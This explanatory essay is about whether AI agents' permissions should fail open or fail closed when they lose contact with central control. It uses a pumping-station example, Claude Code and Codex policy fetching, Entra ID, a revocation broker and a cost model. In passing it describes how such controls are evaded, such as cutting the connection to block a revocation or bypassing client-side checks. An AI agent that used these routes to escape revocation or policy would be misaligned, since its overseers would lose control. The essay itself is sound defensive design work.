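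Suppose the station loses its line 50 times a year, for two hours on average, and head office revokes an agent's permission there once every two years. The line is then down for 100 of the year's 8,760 hours. If revocations come at random moments, each has about a 1 in 88 chance of coming while the line is down, so head office would be unable to deliver one about once in 175 years. To guard against this, a controller that fails closed would stop a valid agent for 100 hours every year.

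Stopping can also be dangerous, because the agent may be the only operator at the station when a flood arrives. If head office's server fails, every agent that depends on it stops at the same time, so there may not be enough technicians to take over.

Strict rules can also weaken security indirectly. A technician who has found the valve blocked three times this month may start keeping a permanent token in the van, which head office also can't revoke offline.

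### The case for stopping

The figure of 175 years depends on the assumption that revocations and outages are independent. If head office revokes a permission because someone has stolen the tablet, the thief has good reason to cut the connection. Langley made the same objection to browsers that accepted a certificate when a revocation check failed.

An agent can also lose its connection just when its permissions need to be revoked without a thief being involved. A storm that cuts the line may also damage the reservoir's level sensor, and head office may then want to stop the agent from relying on that sensor. During a cyberattack, a company may disconnect parts of its own network to contain the damage while it is revoking hundreds of credentials.

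Either rule gives someone a reason to cut the line. If the controller fails open, someone with a revoked token can cut the line to keep using it. If it fails closed, anyone can shut down the station by cutting the line, even without a token. At a station that protects a town from flooding, the company may reasonably worry more about a shutdown.

### Coding agents that cannot load their rules

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a developer's computer. A company can set central rules for them, such as a list of commands they may not run. An agent that can't fetch the current rules may work under outdated ones or none at all.

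Claude Code fetches its organisation's settings from Anthropic when it starts, then checks for changes every hour and keeps a local copy. If a fetch fails at startup, it warns the developer and uses the local copy. On a computer that has never fetched the settings, it normally starts without them, although it still obeys any rules the organisation has installed on the computer. Even when the first fetch succeeds, the session may run briefly before the settings arrive.

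If a company turns on the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` option, Claude Code exits at startup unless it can fetch a fresh copy of its remote settings. The local copy of the settings includes this option, so the requirement still applies at later startups even if the network is down. The login commands still work, because an expired login may be the reason the fetch failed. Any rule that fails closed needs a similar exception for whatever would restore the connection.

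The strict option applies only when a session starts, so if an hourly check fails later, the session continues with the rules it has. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change in policy. A company with long-running agents would have to restart them regularly to get much benefit from the option.

Claude Code ignores some values in its local copy until the server confirms them, including login credentials and the addresses through which it sends its traffic. An outdated or malicious value there could otherwise redirect the request that would correct it. The valve controller needs the same protection, because an old policy with the wrong update server could prevent the controller from receiving a new one.

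Claude Code's model normally runs in the cloud, so a complete loss of connection stops the agent anyway. The choice between failing open and failing closed matters when the settings request fails but the agent can still reach the model, which a developer could cause deliberately. Anthropic describes these settings as a client-side control and not a security boundary, because users can bypass them on a computer that their organization doesn't manage.

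OpenAI has published two conflicting accounts of how Codex handles a company's requirements. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a "best-effort" system. Codex first looks for an unexpired local copy of the requirements. If there isn't one, it tries several times to fetch them, and if that fails, it continues without them.

This is looser than Claude Code's default, because the rules disappear during a long outage instead of just becoming outdated. Expiry makes permissions safer but restrictions less safe, because an agent can do more once its list of forbidden commands expires and nothing replaces it. A restriction should therefore stay in force after its expiry date, or the agent should stop.

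A copy of the source code from April 2026 shows a stricter rule. OpenAI's programmers say in a comment that Codex fails closed for Business and Enterprise accounts, so it refuses to load its configuration without the requirements. The local copy of the requirements expires after 30 minutes, and Codex tries to refresh it every five. At startup, Codex tries up to five times to fetch the requirements and gives up after 15 seconds.

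OpenAI (2026) reached this design in stages. The first version, on 30 January, failed open, with a note to change this later. OpenAI added a signed local copy on 11 February and made the command-line version fail closed on 27 February. The June documentation may be out of date, or OpenAI may have changed the behaviour again. A company that depends on this behaviour can test it by blocking the request on a spare computer, waiting for the local copy to expire and then starting Codex.

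If the April code is still current, Codex in effect lets a disconnected computer start new sessions for up to 30 minutes. But as with the old valve motor, the only check is in the agent's own software. The programmer who added the signature wrote that it was meant to prevent "unsophisticated tampering", since a determined user could build a version of Codex without the checks.

### Existing sessions and new ones

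Microsoft makes a similar choice for whole companies in Entra ID, its login service. One feature, continuous access evaluation, lets services that support it act on events such as an administrator revoking someone's access, without waiting for a token to expire. Microsoft therefore lets tokens last up to 28 hours in these sessions, compared with one hour by default for software that doesn't support the feature. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without affecting security. According to Virtualization Review (2026), revocation takes minutes for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

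Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". The main danger is a service that stops receiving events. If it kept accepting tokens, a revoked user or agent could have access for up to 28 hours instead of one. Microsoft's claim about security therefore holds only while the service receives those events.

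Entra can also fail entirely, and then nobody can check in. Microsoft runs a separate backup service that issues new tokens for existing sessions during an outage. Microsoft says existing sessions account for more than 90% of Entra's authentications. The backup service doesn't support new sessions or guests. According to Virtualization Review, sessions from the previous three days should keep working.

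When the backup service can't check a condition in a company's access policy in real time, a setting called resilience defaults lets it rely on information from the start of the session. Administrators can turn this setting off for individual policies, and Microsoft then blocks access during an outage whenever it can't evaluate a condition. A company could therefore leave the setting on for email and turn it off for its payroll system.

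Virtualization Review notes that changes to group membership don't work during such an outage. A company that normally withdraws access by removing people from a group would have to wait until Entra recovered, or block them at each service separately.

The distinction between existing and new sessions would suit the pumping station too. The controller could let an agent continue if head office approved it that morning, because the approval is some evidence that the agent is legitimate. It could refuse an agent that first appears during the storm, without any such evidence. This would not stop a thief who took the tablet mid-session.

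### A broker that refuses without current information

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule for agents that change companies' cloud systems. The agent holds no credentials for making changes. It sends each proposed change to a gate, which approves it by signing a certificate. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate again just before carrying out the change.

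The certificate contains the current value of a shared revocation counter. To cancel all outstanding approvals, the company raises the counter, and the broker refuses any certificate with the old number. This is simple and fast, but it also cancels valid agents' approvals, so those agents have to get their changes approved again.

The broker fetches the counter's value every five seconds and treats each value as valid for five seconds. If it can't get a new value, it treats the counter as having risen and refuses the change. He and Yu require this for high-risk work so that an attacker can't use old certificates by isolating the broker. In an emergency, people can use a procedure outside the agent's route.

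The exposure can last longer than five seconds, because the broker obtains a short-lived credential to carry out each change it approves. This credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, which doesn't offer a shorter one for this purpose. He and Yu limit what each credential can do, so a thief who copied one couldn't use it for much beyond the approved change.

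An answer that arrives slightly late may also cause the broker to refuse valid requests, whereas Deochake's verifiers tolerate three missed heartbeats.

The broker also refuses a change if the system's condition has shifted too much since the gate approved it. The valve controller could run this check without a connection. If head office approved opening the valve when the reservoir was at five metres and the level has since fallen to three, the controller can refuse, even if nobody has revoked the permission.

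He and Yu's rule suits their setting because their broker and revocation service share a private network in one data-centre region, where long disconnections should be rare, and because most changes to a cloud system can wait an hour. Under the same rule, the pumping station's agent would be idle for nearly all of its 100 hours of outages a year.

### Authority that shrinks with time

The company can set different rules for different actions, based on how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

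- The agent can continue for a long time with actions that do little harm and that someone can reverse, such as adjusting the brightness of a display.
- It can continue for a shorter time with actions whose harm builds up gradually, such as letting water run to waste.
- It needs an action budget for small actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a text message to customers.
- It needs fresh approval for actions that could do great harm at once.

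Codex already sorts some actions in this way, though not by time offline. According to OpenAI, Codex asks for approval if a tool's description marks an action as destructive, even if the description also marks it as read-only. A careless or dishonest author could leave out the destructive mark, so the company's engineers should do the sorting at the station.

Reading data can belong in the most dangerous group, as the theft of Cloudflare's support cases showed. Reading door codes or customer records is far more dangerous than reading a sensor.

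In the following scheme for the station, leaving the valve a quarter open wastes water, opening it fully floods a road, and closing it is always safe.

| Controller's contact with head office | Read sensors | Open valve up to a quarter | Open valve further | Close valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Yes | Yes | With head office's approval each time | Yes |
| Lost for under 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Only if a technician turns a key | Yes |
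| Lost for 5 to 14 hours | Yes | Only if a technician turns a key | Only if a technician turns a key | Yes |
| Lost for over 14 hours | No | Only if a technician turns a key | Only if a technician turns a key | Yes |

This needs no new technology. Head office can give each permission in the token its own end time and renew all of them often while the line is up. The controller, not the tablet, has to measure the time. The key should not be carried in the same bag as the tablet.

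### Chip cards and uncrewed aircraft

Payment cards have worked offline under graded limits for decades. Under EMV, the technical standard behind chip cards, the bank can store two limits on the card for consecutive offline purchases. Up to the lower limit, a shop's terminal may approve small purchases by itself. Above it, the terminal tries to reach the bank but may still approve the purchase if it can't. Above the upper limit, the terminal normally refuses the purchase if it can't reach the bank. A successful online check resets the count.

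The terminal also has a "floor limit", and it must check any single purchase above that amount online with the bank. It checks some smaller purchases too, chosen at random, so a thief can't be sure of avoiding a check by spending little.

The card's chip keeps the count, so a thief can't get a new allowance by going to another shop. This is the arrangement suggested earlier for an agent with several disconnected verifiers. Banks can also put a price on the remaining risk, since fraud within the limits costs them a known amount. The water company can price wasted water in the same way, but not the danger to people on a flooded road.

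An uncrewed aircraft is a closer comparison for machines, because it can't stop when it loses the radio link to its pilot. Its operators plan a lost-link procedure before take-off. Typically, the aircraft circles for a while and tries to reconnect, then flies a set route to a landing place. If it can't get there, it may come down somewhere chosen to limit harm. In the United States, it also switches its transponder to code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know it has lost its link.

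The aircraft thus loses permission to continue its mission but keeps permission to fly home, and others can predict what it will do. The pumping station could likewise show a warning light when the controller has lost contact with head office, so that a repair crew knows which actions the agent can still take.

A lost-link procedure can fail when the operators need it. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The water company should therefore occasionally disconnect a station on purpose and check that the agent's permissions end when they should.

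### What "stop" means for a valve

Suppose the line fails at noon and the agent's permission to open the valve a quarter of the way ends at 4:36 p.m. At 4:20 the agent opens the valve to flush a pipe, which takes 40 minutes. If "stop" means the controller refuses every command after 4:36, it will also refuse the command to close the valve. Water will then run until someone arrives, which does more harm than letting the agent finish the flush.

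The controller could avoid this by checking, before it opens the valve, that enough time remains for the whole job. At 4:20 only 16 minutes remain, so it would not start. The check doesn't help if a revocation arrives halfway through the flush, so the controller also needs its own fixed program for closing the valve. Then nobody has to trust a revoked agent to send the closing command.

The program has to suit the machine. Closing a large valve too quickly can send a pressure surge through the pipe and burst it. At another station, closing a valve might cut off a hospital's water, so the safe position there could be open. A pump may have to keep running to cool itself.

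Engineers also use "fail open" and "fail closed" to describe the valve itself, which can cause confusion. A fail-closed valve shuts when it loses power, usually because a spring closes it. A controller that fails closed in the security sense refuses all commands, but the valve may stay open. The company has to specify both which commands the controller refuses and the position the valve ends up in.

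Software can also do damage by stopping partway through a task. An agent moving customer records might lose its permission after deleting the old copy and before completing the new one. A sudden stop can also leave it unclear whether an action happened, as with the lost payment confirmation in Zhu and Wang's example. In He and Yu's design, if the broker crashes when a change may already have happened, it treats the approval as used unless it can prove otherwise, and the agent has to apply for a new one.

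### Choosing the length of the allowance

How long should a cut-off agent keep a permission? The answer depends on the costs of both mistakes, which a simple model can compare. Suppose that

- head office revokes the permission *r* times a year;
- a revoked agent does harm worth *h* for each hour it keeps working;
- the line fails *n* times a year, for *m* hours on average;
- each hour for which the controller stops a valid agent costs *c*.

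If the controller allows *T* hours offline, then

yearly cost = *r* · *h* · *T* + *n* · *c* · *m* · e^(−*T*/*m*).

The part *r* · *h* · *T* is the harm from revoked agents, each of which works for the full *T* hours. The rest is the loss from stopping valid agents. This part assumes that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. Under that assumption, a share e^(−*T*/*m*) of outages outlast the allowance, and those continue for another *m* hours on average.

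One more hour of allowance adds *r* · *h* to the yearly harm. It saves *c* in each outage that is still going on, which is worth *n* · *c* · e^(−*T*/*m*) a year. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, so the best allowance is

*T* = *m* · ln(*nc* / *rh*),

or zero if *rh* is at least as large as *nc*.

The station has 50 outages a year, averaging two hours each, and one revocation every two years, so *r* is 0.5. If stopping a valid agent costs $100 an hour and a revoked agent wastes $1,000 of water an hour, then *T* = 2 · ln(5,000 / 500), or about 4.6 hours.

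| Allowance | Harm from revoked agents | Cost of stopping valid agents | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 hour | $500 | $6,065 | $6,565 |
| 4.6 hours | $2,303 | $1,000 | $3,303 |
| 8 hours | $4,000 | $183 | $4,183 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

With these figures, a whole day's allowance is worse than none. If the harm were $10,000 an hour, the best allowance would be zero. If it were $10 an hour, as it might be for sensor readings, the best allowance would be 13.8 hours. The scheme for the station described above uses these times, rounded.

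The company doesn't need very accurate figures. If the harm were really $2,000 an hour, the best allowance would be 3.2 hours, which would cost $5,219 a year. Using 4.6 hours by mistake would cost $5,605 a year, or about 7% more.

### Where the model breaks down

In the model, every outage starts with the full allowance. In practice, an agent that renews its permission once an hour may have up to an hour less when the connection fails.

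A more important assumption is that a revoked agent stays offline for all of *T*. This holds when a thief cuts the line, but it is far too pessimistic for routine revocations. If revocations and outages were unrelated, and revocations took effect as soon as the line returned, a controller with no time limit would leave a revoked agent working for 82 seconds on average. That would cost the station about $11 a year, compared with $10,000 for failing closed.

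So the choice depends mostly on how often the person or agent losing the permission would block the revocation. If that happens in one revocation out of ten, the company can use 0.05 for *r* instead of 0.5. The best allowance then rises from 4.6 hours to 9.2, or from zero to 4.6 if the harm is $10,000 an hour. The company can roughly estimate this frequency from its records of why it revoked past permissions. An estimate based on past staff changes may be too low once thieves learn that cutting the line blocks a revocation.

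The exponential distribution also underestimates how often long outages happen. With a mean of two hours and 50 outages a year, it predicts a 30-hour storm outage about once in 65,000 years. Even if such a storm came every year, it wouldn't by itself justify a longer allowance with these figures, because each extra hour would save $100 during the storm and add $500 to the expected harm. The extra hours would be worthwhile if stopping the agent in a storm cost $1,000 an hour. The company should therefore consider dangerous weather separately instead of using a single average for *c*.

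Finally, the model's assumption that harm builds up steadily is wrong for a single irreversible act. A revoked agent that can flood the road needs only a minute to do it. If the flood does harm *H*, the expected yearly harm is about *r* · *H* whether the allowance is ten minutes or ten days, so shortening it from eight hours to four achieves almost nothing.

The company's only sensible options are then to forbid the act offline or accept the risk for the whole outage. Forbidding it costs $10,000 a year in stopped work, so on average this saves money if a flood would cost more than $20,000. An average is a poor guide if the flood could kill someone, because no number of uneventful outages makes up for a death. The station can still allow the valve to open in an emergency if the technician has to turn the key, or if a metal stop keeps it from opening far enough to flood the road.
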